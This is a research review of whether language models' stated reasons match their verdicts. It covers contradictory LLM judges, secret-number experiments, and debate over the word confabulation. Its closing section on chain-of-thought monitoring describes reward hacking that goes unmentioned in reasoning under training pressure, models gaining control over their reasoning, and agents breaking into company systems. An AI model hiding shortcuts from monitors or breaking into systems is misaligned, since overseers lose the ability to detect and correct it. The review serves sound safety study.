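Choice blindness suggests that a speaker may simply take the verdict as given and produce whatever reasons support it. Reasons produced this way would agree with the verdict, so a contradiction between them is evidence against this account.

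A contradiction can be strong evidence against simple fitting. Suppose, using invented numbers, that simple fitting produces a contradiction 1% of the time, because the model occasionally fails to match its reasons to the verdict, while a process that doesn't use the verdict produces one 20% of the time. If the two accounts start out equally likely, a contradiction lowers the probability of simple fitting from 50% to about 5%. Agreement raises it only to about 55%, because agreement is likely under both accounts.

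The inference covers only the response that contains the contradiction. A judge that contradicts itself in 5% of its reviews may still be fitting its reasons to its verdicts in the other 95%. A contradiction also doesn't show that the reasons are honest. The model may have fitted them to a different verdict that it was leaning towards before it gave its final one. Some of Wu's annotators did something similar when they justified the answer they had originally picked while looking at the other answer.

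What a contradiction shows also depends on whether the verdict or the reasons came first. When the verdict comes first, as in the code reviews, the model has already written it by the time it explains it. If the explanation still argues against the verdict, it must depend on something else, most likely the code. When the reasons come first, the model has no written verdict to fit them to, and a contradiction shows that it did not simply derive its verdict from them. In either order, the contradiction does not show whether the verdict or the reasons are right, as GPT-5-mini's two mistakes illustrate.

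### Five explanations

At least five things can put a verdict and its reasons at odds, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | Prediction | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The selection rule drew an unlikely token. | With the same reasons, nearly every new draw gives a verdict that matches them. | Keep the reasons and draw the verdict again many times. |
| The model misread or reversed a label. | The contradiction disappears when the labels are clearer. | Rename the labels. |
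| A bias moved the verdict after sound reasoning. | The verdict follows something irrelevant, such as which answer came first. | Reverse the order of the answers. |
| The reasons were a failed attempt to defend an earlier verdict. | The model gives the same verdict with no reasons at all, and better reasons for the other side don't change it. | Ask for the verdict first, then supply different reasons. |
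| Software misread the output. | The raw text contains a different verdict. | Read the raw output. |

Reading the raw output comes first because it takes little effort and because a software fault makes the other tests meaningless. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, reading transcripts in which the model settled on the wrong answer "Venus" revealed that a script was turning INCORRECT into CORRECT. The paper recommends looking for impossible counts, such as no wrong answers at all, before trusting any labels. Rastogi's program recorded an option the model had just rejected as the model's choice in 17.1% of checkable responses, but it produced nothing so obviously impossible.

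Evaluation programs can also misread a judge by taking its verdict from the scores of its first token, as many do to avoid generating the rest of the response. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that three Qwen3 judges didn't open with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. The program extracts a letter anyway. On the 924 pairs where a judge had not opened with a verdict, swapping the two answers changed the judge's verdict after writing its response 47.5% of the time but changed the program's reading 89.7% of the time, so the program was mostly recording which answer came first.

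Even judges that did open with a letter switched to the other one while reasoning on up to 5.5% of pairs. A program that stored the first letter alongside the explanation would report a contradiction, though a person reading the response would see that the judge had revised its verdict.

### Drawing the verdict again

Researchers could test whether an unlucky draw explains a proverb mismatch by keeping Qwen 3's reasoning word for word and drawing the final letter again, say 20 times. If E comes up 19 times, the original letter was probably an unlucky draw. If the wrong letter keeps coming up, something more systematic produced it.

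The reasons need to stay fixed, because running the whole request again produces new ones, and a changed verdict may follow from those. Verdicts also vary between runs of the same request. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) sent six judges the same requests three times and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

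The best evidence against unlucky draws as a general explanation comes from a logic exercise. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) gave models the truth tables of logical operators, some under invented names such as TARN, and asked them to evaluate chains of operations. On chains of seven steps, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong final answers, all after writing every step correctly. In a separate run, it gave 34 wrong answers, and each time its last step came to True but its answer was False.

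Lowering the temperature didn't remove these contradictions, which suggests that random draws didn't cause them. Claude contradicted itself in 57 of 900 attempts at a temperature of 0, where the program always takes the top-scoring token, in 53 at 0.5 and in 51 at 1.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the fault is structural. That is fair for the overall rate of mistakes, but less so for any particular one. When they reran the 31 problems at temperature 0, the setting that had produced the mistakes, the contradiction recurred only 46% of the time. A hosted model's output evidently varies even at that setting.

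The choice of hosting service can affect a model's verdict more than the temperature setting does. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, ran the open model gpt-oss-120b on two hosting services, using the same prompts and always selecting the most likely token. The verdicts differed on 22.2% of claims. Anyone who regenerates a verdict that contradicts its reasons should therefore use the service that produced it.

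### Renaming labels and reversing the order

GPT-5-mini seems to have contradicted itself twice because it mixed up what "correct" referred to. Both times it concluded that the draft was fine and then wrote "correct", but the instructions used that word to mean that the grader's criticism was correct. That mistake would explain why one verdict was wrong and the other was right only by accident. This is a guess from two examples. An easy test would be to change the labels to "the grader is right" and "the draft is right" and see whether the contradictions go away.

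The way a prompt explains its labels affects verdicts. Xu had judges check claims against evidence using four labels: "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" and "not enough evidence". The standard prompt explained at length when to choose "conflicting" and gave three examples. With that prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra chose "supports" or "refutes" for 29.3% of the claims that the benchmark counted as conflicting. When Xu cut the explanation to a short phrase per label, the figure rose to 63.3% on the same evidence.

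Claude's habit of answering False after working out True looks more like a bias. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to False when uncertainty builds up over a long chain. They didn't rename the answers, so a bias against the word "True" would explain the results equally well. When they made Claude name each step and look up the relevant row of the truth table, it made no mistakes in 300 problems. Claude could therefore do the task, and changing how it set out the steps was enough to make its answer match them.

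Position is the obvious bias to check in judges that compare two answers. Mikhailov and colleagues reversed the order of the responses and found that judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. They chose whichever response came first in 15.0% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 4.2%. The judges gave no reasons, so the test doesn't show that position caused contradictions between reasons and verdicts. A bias produces such a contradiction only when it affects the verdict but not the reasons. A judge that leans towards the first response from the start may also write reasons in its favour, and then its reasons and verdict will agree.

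To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the reasons but swap the responses and exchange the labels "A" and "B" in the reasons to match. Suppose the reasons favour response A but the verdict is B. If position caused that verdict, the judge will answer B again after the swap, and the relabelled reasons will now support it.

A more general bias may explain another of Xu's results. In one version of the task, judges listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict with the list in their context. The instructions told them to call mixed evidence conflicting. GPT-5.6 Terra ruled for or against 27 of the claims that the benchmark counted as conflicting, and on 18 of those it had itself listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 33 claims and had listed opposing evidence on 23 of them. Xu therefore describes these judges as overriding what they had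 written down.

Some of them may have found the opposing items minor, which would not be a contradiction. Still, the result shows that a judge can list the considerations and then reach a verdict that a reader would not predict from the list alone.

### Verdicts that came before the reasons

In the code reviews, GPT-4o gives its verdict before explaining it. It writes NO, has to explain why, and finds nothing wrong with the code, so the explanation reads as a failed defence of the verdict. If this is what happened, its contradictions should occur mostly on correct code, where there is no bug to find. Jin and Chen know which code was correct, so their data could settle the question, but their breakdown of contradictions doesn't separate correct code from incorrect code.

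Gemini's contradictions suggest a different explanation, in which a model approves the code, examines it more closely while writing its reasons, and finds a problem when it can no longer change the verdict. The judges in Villuri and colleagues' study could revise a verdict by writing a second letter, but a form with a single space for the verdict at the top turns the same revision into a contradiction. If this explanation is right, the reasons are better informed than the verdict. They may still be wrong, because models also report bugs that don't exist, as they did very often in Jin and Chen's study.

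When a model writes its reasons first, the verdict it reached earlier is hidden. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tracked an estimate of a model's settled answer as it reasoned, and examined about 168,000 steps where the text did not match the estimate. The most common type was a step written after the estimate had stopped changing. These made up 37% to 75% of the mismatched steps, depending on the model. Replacing their text left accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

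A model may settle on B before it writes its reasons, then write a balanced argument that happens to favour A, and still answer B. If so, it should still answer B when researchers remove the reasons or strengthen the case for A. This explanation is only a possibility, because the paper tracked steps in the reasoning, not contradictions in the final answer.

### Why the verdict token reveals so little

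A model's scores for the possible verdict tokens seem to make most of these tests unnecessary. A narrow lead for B over A would mean the verdict was a close call or a slip, while a wide lead would mean B was the intended verdict.

The trouble is that B nearly always wins easily after written reasoning. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges often spread their probability over fewer scores once they had reasoned in writing. Xu's measurements are more extreme. In 279 responses where gpt-oss-120b gave its reasons before its verdict, the verdict it gave had a median probability of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. At that level, sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce a different token at most about once in 50,000 verdicts.

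On 57 claims the model chose one side although the benchmark's label was "conflicting", and that label never appeared among the twenty most likely tokens. Xu's explanation is that the model had already decided in its written reasoning, and the verdict token only copied that decision. If so, the label's absence does not show that the model never considered it. Asking for a single letter instead did not help, because the next most likely tokens were punctuation marks and fragments of text, and the other verdict letters had probabilities below one in twenty billion.

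These figures make it unlikely that contradictions come from sampling a low-probability token at the verdict, at least for this model and format. Sampling could have gone wrong earlier, in the sentence that committed the response to an answer, but then the written reasons would usually end up supporting the wrong answer too. Xu did not single out self-contradictory responses, where the verdict token's probability could still be useful. A low probability would suggest a sampling slip, while a high one would rule out a slip at that token but not the other explanations.

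Reading the scores earlier has a different problem, which is that the model may not have a verdict until its written reasons settle on one. Villuri and colleagues found that forcing a verdict before then mostly returns whichever answer came first. Sampling the verdict again has the same limitation as reading its score, since the samples come from the same probabilities. It can identify slips, but not what produced a verdict that keeps recurring.

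### Sorting sixty contradictions

An invented example shows how the tests might be used together. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, it writes its reasons and then the letter of the better answer, with no ties allowed. In 60 cases, the recorded letter contradicts the reasons.

Someone reads the raw text of all 60 cases and finds that in 12, the judge gave the letter its reasons supported but the software recorded the other one. That leaves 48 real contradictions. The researchers resample each verdict 20 times with the reasons fixed, and in 9 cases at least 18 of the new verdicts match the reasons. Of the remaining 39 verdicts, 10 match the reasons when the researchers replace each answer's letter with a short description, and 14 of the other 29 match when they swap the order of the answers. In 8 of the last 15 cases, the judge gives the same verdict before writing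 any reasons and keeps it when the researchers supply a stronger case for the other answer, which leaves 7 unexplained.

To find out which side was right, the researchers have experts choose the better answer in each of the 48 pairs:

| Apparent cause (all numbers invented) | Contradictions | Reasons favoured the better answer | Verdict was the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlucky draw | 9 | 7 | 2 |
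| Confusing label | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Position | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Earlier verdict | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Unexplained | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 30 | 18 |

These tests can assign a contradiction to the wrong cause, because any change to a prompt alters some verdicts, including ones that never contradicted their reasons. If renaming the labels changes 5% of ordinary verdicts, about 2 of the 39 would have changed anyway. Reversing the order changed about 35% of the verdicts from Mikhailov and colleagues' judges. At that rate, about 10 of the 29 would have changed whatever the cause of the contradiction, which leaves only about 4 of the 14 to attribute to position. The researchers need to run the same tests on a sample of judgments without contradictions and compare the rates. They should also run every test on all 48 cases, because a verdict can be sensitive to both labels and position, and running the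 tests in sequence counts it only under the first.

### Being right and being the cause

In this example, always following the reasons would correct 30 verdicts and make 18 correct ones wrong, raising accuracy over the 1,000 judgments by a modest 1.2 percentage points. That gain isn't evidence of how the judge reached its verdicts. In the 14 position cases, the reasons favour the better answer nine times, but if the test is right, position decided all 14 verdicts and the reasons decided none. The eight earlier verdicts are mostly right, but that doesn't show what led the judge to them.

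Jin and Chen could check whether a model's verdict was correct without knowing anything about how the model reached it. When a model rejected some code and proposed a fix, they ran both versions on a set of tests, and if the original passed, they usually overturned the rejection. This cut GPT-4o's false rejection rate on the largest set of problems from 88.7% to 40.0%.

Correctness can be hard to establish too. Xu's finding that judges wrongly gave one-sided verdicts depends on the benchmark's "conflicting" labels. Two reviewers independently relabelled 20 of the claims. One thought the conflict should stand for three claims and the other for two, with no claim in common. If people can't agree on which claims are conflicting, a judge's one-sided verdict may be no worse than its balanced list of evidence.

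The contradictions reported by Rao and colleagues are the clearest case of good reasons with a bad verdict. When the researchers showed Claude its own 31 chains in new conversations and asked what value the last step had reached, it answered correctly every time, and GPT-4o did so for 30 of the 31. Someone who wants the answer to the logic problem should therefore take it from the reasoning.

They also describe the reasoning as faithful, which is harder to accept because the written steps led to True and Claude answered False. The steps may describe a computation that took place, but something they don't mention must also have helped produce the answer. The new conversations show that the right value was available, but not why Claude failed to use it the first time.

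## Where the comparison with people fails

In the card trick, the experimenter saw which photograph the participant pointed to, so he knew when a later explanation was about the wrong photograph. People often ask language models about choices that nobody saw, and sometimes the model hasn't made a choice.

### A secret number

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this with a guessing game on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt listed ten numbered options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". After a few yes-or-no questions, Shkolnikov asked which option it had chosen.

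Until that last question, the model's state depends only on the text so far, so every game with the same text reaches the same state. Suppose researchers restore that state many times and sample an answer each time, getting 3 in one run and 7 in another. The runs were identical until the program drew the answer, so neither number can be a choice the model had already made in that run. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating a later report or explanation of a choice as evidence that the choice or the reason existed earlier.

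The models' reports depended on what the text already contained:

| What the text contained before the question | What the model reported |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction to choose secretly | Answers spread across the ten options |
| A statement that its secret choice was option 8 | Option 8, with about 99.9% of the answer probability |
| A choice that the model had drawn earlier | The same choice in about 99% of branches |

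When Shkolnikov asked for the value behind the secret option rather than its position in the list, both models gave the right value in all 160 cases. The question therefore works when the choice is written down and the model can look it up in the text, but this doesn't show that the question would also retrieve a choice held only in the model's activations.

Shkolnikov also asked the models why they had chosen their option. When the text contained no reason, the models produced a new one to fit whichever choice sampling had produced. In a control, the text supplied both a choice and a reason (option 8, because it is even-numbered), and the models repeated that reason.

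Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested 17 models without needing access to their internal states. They told each model to think of a whole number from 1 to 10, then asked whether it was a particular number. They repeated this 200 times for each of the ten numbers. A model that had really picked a number, and answered honestly, would say yes to each number exactly as often as it picked it. The ten rates would then add up to 1:

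P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

Eleven of the models had totals of 0.05 or less because they said no to nearly everything. The total for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o changed with the range, from 2.18 with three numbers to choose from to 0.08 with twenty, so its score of 1.085 on another range only looks like success. A model that had picked a number but denied it would also get a low total, but it couldn't get 2.18.

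Contradictions within a guessing game are weaker evidence that a model has no object in mind. Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with other things. Its answers became impossible to reconcile in 86.5% of games. But they still did in 79% of games when GPT-4o was told at every step which object it was supposed to have in mind. Most of the contradictions evidently came from bad comparisons rather than the lack of a chosen object.

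The same caution applies to a recent test of ChatGPT Voice. In *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) played five games in which ChatGPT claimed to have picked a five-digit number and then scored their guesses. It contradicted itself in all five. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possible number, but when the researchers guessed it, ChatGPT said they were wrong. In four games, the number it named at the end clashed with at least four of its own answers, and in the fifth it said it had forgotten the number. It may never have picked a number, or it may have picked one and scored the guesses badly.

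Even perfectly consistent answers wouldn't prove that there was a number. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated a host that never settles on one. After each guess, it picks any number that fits all its answers so far, scores the guess against that number and discards it. Players need 5.92 guesses on average to beat this host, the same as against an honest one. The researchers propose having ordinary code draw the number and publish a coded fingerprint of it before the first guess, so that the player can check the number against the fingerprint at the end. The original choice can then be verified, as it could in the card trick.

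### When there was no choice to misreport

Choice blindness requires an earlier choice that the person then misreports. In Shkolnikov's basic game, the model's statement "I chose 7" is false because the model had not chosen anything, so it was not failing to notice a swap.

This doesn't undermine every experiment on models. Wu's judges had written their verdicts before the user misreported them. Wang and colleagues inserted answers only where the model already had a stable preference, which is a reasonable substitute for a recorded choice. The problem is worst when a model has almost no preference. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 55% chance and B 45%, and the program draws B. The judge can describe B's strengths, which may explain why B had a 45% chance, but B was selected over A by chance.

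Qwen 3's proverb mismatches are a different case, because the model had already written that the answer was E. The secret-number result can't show whether the letter or the reasoning was wrong.

Some models seem to choose a topic before they write their first word. The experiments with stored intentions suggested this about Llama-3.1-70B. G. and Lindsey also sampled 50 of its replies to each of eight open prompts, such as "Think of a food". It repeated its most common topic much more often than it had before it was trained as an assistant.

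*Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested whether language models plan rhymes in advance. The researchers copied activations from a verse whose first line ended in "fear" into one whose first line ended in "fright", to see whether the next line would rhyme with "fear". Copying the activations at the line break worked up to 63% of the time in Gemma 3 27B, but had essentially no effect in smaller Gemma models or in Llama models up to 70 billion parameters. Those models may use the last word of the first line directly when they generate the rhyme, or they may store a plan somewhere else.

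These results are compatible with Shkolnikov's. The argument from identical states rules out a choice that differs from run to run, but not one that the prompt produces every time. If a model answered 7 in every run, it might have settled on 7 before the question. In the number game, where there is little reason to favour one option over another, the spread of answers is evidence against such an early choice. A model has more basis for choosing among foods or rhymes, so it is more likely to settle on one early.

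### Other differences, and which way they cut

People in the card trick had to rely on memory, while a model can catch a false report by rereading its earlier answer. But Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that many services discard a model's hidden reasoning at the end of each turn, although some newer ones keep it. A model asked for an explanation in the next turn may therefore have its verdict but not the reasoning that led to it, which a person would remember. In that respect, a model's later explanation is less trustworthy than a person's.

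In Wu's experiment, the false report is also in plain view, directly below the judge's real verdict. A model that goes along with it may have noticed the mismatch, so "blindness" may be the wrong word. Prefills are closer to a hidden trick, because a model has usually written the text in its own turn.

Developers train models to be agreeable, which further weakens the case for describing a model's acceptance of a swap as blindness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) lists sycophancy among the reasons that a model's explanation may be coherent but misleading. People are polite too, but the cursor experiment gave participants an easy way to reject swapped faces, and they still accepted most of them. The nearest equivalent test for models is to switch off the components that carry the user's opinion, as Chen and colleagues did.

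Models also learn to explain themselves from text that people wrote. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that a model tends to reproduce the explanation a person would probably give, which works well in common cases and less well in unusual ones. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people do something similar when they explain themselves, but people are at least applying a theory of people to a person. A model that says it added two numbers by carrying the one is applying that theory to a system that may add differently, so a plausible reason is less likely to be the real one than it would be for a person.

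How much this matters depends on the task. In the editing test by Kalyvas and colleagues, larger models did better and more often targeted the evidence people would cite, so the real influences on them were closer to human-sounding reasons. But when the prompt steered models with rationales, their edits looked more human and were less faithful. Resemblance to a human explanation is therefore poor evidence of faithfulness.

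Unlike people in choice blindness experiments, who explain a choice after making it, a model can write its reasons first, so they can affect its verdict, although it may settle on an answer before it finishes writing them. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action agents preferred as they reasoned. Their preference changed 6.0 times on average before it settled, and only 37.0% of decisions had settled before the reasoning first mentioned an action relevant to the decision. Even when an agent gave its eventual action a probability above 0.9, its preference had an 8.9% chance of switching again. A good deal of the reasoning also came after the decision, so the same chain of thought can contain both deliberation and justification.

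The last difference is the most useful to researchers. Asking someone about a choice can change how they remember it or what they prefer afterwards, and researchers can't undo that before asking a different question. Shkolnikov could restore the model to the same state before each question, so no answer affected the next. Researchers can also run a model with and without a request for reasons to see whether the request itself affects the verdict. And they can alter the model's activations to test whether a suspected cause is real. They can therefore often study what a model is doing directly instead of guessing from human behaviour.

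### Whether to call it confabulation

Early supporters of the word "confabulation" mostly wanted a replacement for "hallucination", the usual name for a model's false statements. *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023), a blog post, compares models to patients whose brain hemispheres can no longer communicate and who invent explanations for what the other half of their body is doing. The post calls the two behaviours identical, which is much too strong. *Confabulation* (2024) gives more modest reasons for preferring the word, including that it doesn't suggest sensory experience or an intention to deceive.

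Writers now use "confabulation" in several senses. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, apply it to any fluent but incorrect content. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses it only for wrong answers that persist no matter what researchers change, short of retraining the model. Neither meaning requires the model to have explained a choice, so a confabulation rate from one of these papers doesn't measure how faithful a model's explanations are.

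Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, make the best case against the word "confabulation". They object that psychologists and philosophers don't agree on what it means. If it means false memory, they add, it requires a personal past to misremember, which chatbots don't have. People also confabulate partly to make sense of events that matter to them, and Pantsar and Fabry see no evidence that chatbots do this.

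Their objections concern factual mistakes, so not all of them carry over to explanations of choices. A clear definition answers the first. The second applies better to the secret number, where there was nothing to remember, than to Wu's judges, whose verdicts were on record. The third is harder to answer. Keeling argues in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge* that people confabulate because they want to have met an obligation to know and explain the reasons for their attitudes. If so, human confabulation has a motive that nobody has shown in a model, even when people and models give similar explanations.

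In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) objects even to the term "post-hoc rationalisation", because it implies too much introspection. He proposes "exoplanation" for text that looks like an explanation but comes from outside the process it describes. In his view, a model that explains its answer is running again, and it can't describe the first run if it has no access to those computations. But models do keep some of what they computed earlier, and editing that stored information can change what they report. It is unclear how much ordinary explanations depend on it. Sarkar also sets a high standard. He would expect a true explanation to refer to things like training data or activations, though he acknowledges that people rarely explain themselves by describing their neurons.

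*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) defends the comparison by arguing that people explaining a decision have as little access to their brain's workings as a model has to its own. The paper does not test this claim, which may underestimate people's self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues' participants knew more about how they had weighed homes and films than outsiders could work out from their choices.

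Barez and colleagues defend the comparison more cautiously. They warn against treating models as human but use confabulation as a cautionary analogy and a source of ideas. One such idea is a separate process that checks a model's reasoning for conflicts with the model's knowledge, though they add that this checker could be as fallible as the process it checks.

The comparison is useful even if models and people produce their explanations in different ways. Researchers got from it the idea of swapping a verdict to see whether the reasons change to match, and of asking whether an outsider could explain a choice just as well. It is also a good warning that a fluent, specific and sincere-sounding reason may have played no part in a decision.

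The word "confabulation" is safest when researchers know that the stated reason is false, as when a model apologized for writing "Rowboat" after someone else had inserted it. It is a bad name for model explanations in general, because some of them are right. In Chacón Sartori's experiments, the models' explanations matched the measurements 41% of the time when the models tuned a compiler and 90% when they tuned a learning algorithm. These explanations were about the outside world, not the models' own computations, but calling them all confabulation would still hide a large difference in accuracy.

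## What this means for oversight that relies on explanations

The harm an unfaithful explanation does depends on how people use it. Suppose a bank has a language model assess loan applications, and the model recommends refusing one, with the explanation that the applicant already owes too much. A loan officer reads this explanation before deciding whether to follow the recommendation. A second model checks the first one's chain of thought for signs of misconduct, such as inventing an applicant's income. If the bank refuses the loan, the law may also require it to tell the applicant why.

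| Who relies on the reasons | What they need | Whether the reasons must be faithful |
|---|---|---|
| The loan officer | Claims to check against the application | No. A large debt can justify a refusal even if it played no part in the model's verdict. |
| The monitor | Text that looks different when the model misbehaves | Only about the misconduct. An admission that the model made up a figure is useful even if the motive it gives is false. |
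| The refused applicant | What actually led to the refusal | Yes, at least for the main causes. |

### Helping a person catch mistakes

A fluent argument for a wrong verdict could make the officer less likely to catch the error. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this on 100 students using visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel. Twenty students worked alone, and the rest saw an AI's answer to each of ten puzzles. Four of the AI's answers were wrong. One group of 20 also read an explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and another saw the probability the AI gave each option.

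Students corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors (about 13 of 80) when they had the explanation and 37.5% (about 30 of 80) when they had the probabilities. To correct an error, they had to reject the AI's answer and choose the right one, so these figures leave out cases where they spotted a mistake but picked another wrong option.

This is weaker evidence against explanations than it looks. The difference among the four kinds of help was not statistically significant (p = .055). The probabilities also came from a different network, trained on these puzzles, so its errors may have been easier to spot than Claude's. Students' overall accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 60.5% across the four kinds of help, compared with 24.6% without help.

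In a smaller study with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the picture. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, while their confidence hardly changed. After they saw the explanation, their confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy did not improve (48.8%).

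The results were very different for logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Students corrected 47.5% of the AI's errors when they saw a model's explanation, 36.2% with an expert's, 35.0% with probabilities and 27.5% with the answer alone. The group with the model's explanations got 72.5% of the questions right and was the only one to score higher than the AI, which got 60%. These differences were significant, but students with the model's explanations still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

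One likely reason, which Cohen and colleagues suggest, is that a verbal argument is easier to compare with a verbal problem than with a picture. They can't isolate this factor, because the model and the quality of its probabilities changed along with the task. On the LSAT questions, the model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so showing a confidence figure instead of explanations would not have helped much.

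*LLM4Trust* (2026) also found a benefit from explanations. Twenty volunteers answered twelve questions about how far to trust someone or something, and were 28.97% more accurate when they had a model's explanations. But if those explanations revealed the model's answers, as explanations usually do, much of the gain may have come from the answers alone.

A sound argument can help someone solve an LSAT question even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness matters more when people want to predict what a model will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

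Readers are also poor judges of whether an explanation is faithful. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that people who see one explanation at a time trust unfaithful ones as much as faithful ones. The loan officer can check whether the applicant's debt is large, but probably can't tell from the explanation whether the debt influenced the model.

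### What a monitor needs from the reasoning

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the usual arrangement in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One advanced model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. For the reasoning to be any help, it has to tell the monitor something about the output that the prompt does not. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses this as conditional mutual information:

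I(Z; O | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z)

Here X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought, O is the output and H is entropy, the measure of uncertainty used earlier for a model's next token. Suppose the prompt alone suggests that a model is equally likely to invent an income or look it up. The uncertainty is then ln 2, or about 0.69. If the reasoning lets a monitor predict which the model will do with 90% confidence, the uncertainty falls to 0.33, so the reasoning provides about 0.37 of information. If the reasoning is the same in both cases, even a perfect monitor can't get any information from it. A real monitor may also miss information that the reasoning does contain.

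A model's reasoning can be informative without being faithful. For example, the model might write that it will fill in an income of $40,000 because the applicant seems trustworthy. The stated motive may be false, but a monitor reading this still learns that the model invented the figure. If the reasoning omitted that step, the monitor would not learn this, even if every other step were described accurately.

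Davies and Bearman (2026) set a stricter standard in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which lists five conditions for monitoring to work: the model must need to reason in text, the text must be readable, the text must be faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must add something beyond watching the model's actions. They are right that unfaithful reasoning can hide what the monitor is looking for. But a monitor looking for invented incomes doesn't need a faithful account of why the model preferred one applicant to another, so a low overall faithfulness score doesn't make monitoring useless.

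Other researchers have made a similar case. METR argued in 2025 that reasoning can be highly informative even when it is unfaithful. The hint tests support this for tasks that models can't do without written steps. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) accept that monitoring lets some misbehaviour through, but recommend it alongside other safety methods.

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts how, in 2026, OpenAI's internal agents broke into computer systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. OpenAI was judging its own system after the event, but the case involved real misconduct rather than a planted hint.

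Reading a model's reasoning adds most when its actions look innocent. But *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. For example, a B looks the same whether or not bias led to it, so the reasoning is the main clue that a grade was biased.

### Training pressure on the reasoning

Training that acts directly on a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning less useful to a monitor. Google estimated this effect by analysing one such training run for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a good grade without properly doing the task.

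According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

If shortcuts increased in proportion to those signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11 to about 46. Anyone who measured cheating by counting suspicious words in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

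This was one small run, unconnected to any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards rather than planning it as an experiment. However, in a comparable run, references to hacking stayed roughly constant after Google removed the reasoning from view, which suggests the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Even at the end, the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor could have caught many of them.

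### Whether monitoring is getting harder

In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The finding is reassuring because a model that can't control what appears in its reasoning would struggle to hide anything there. Cheng later pointed out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. It has unusually strong control over its reasoning, and it was released before there was a benchmark that could detect this.

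By November, OpenAI was less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that could make monitoring harder: solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning contains. Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as they got better at predicting text, and also with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over their reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

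AISI's own tests suggest the same. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on some of the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any working. These problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the problems earlier models could solve this way. If a model can do that much without written steps, its chain of thought is more likely to be optional, and the hint tests found the most omissions in optional reasoning.

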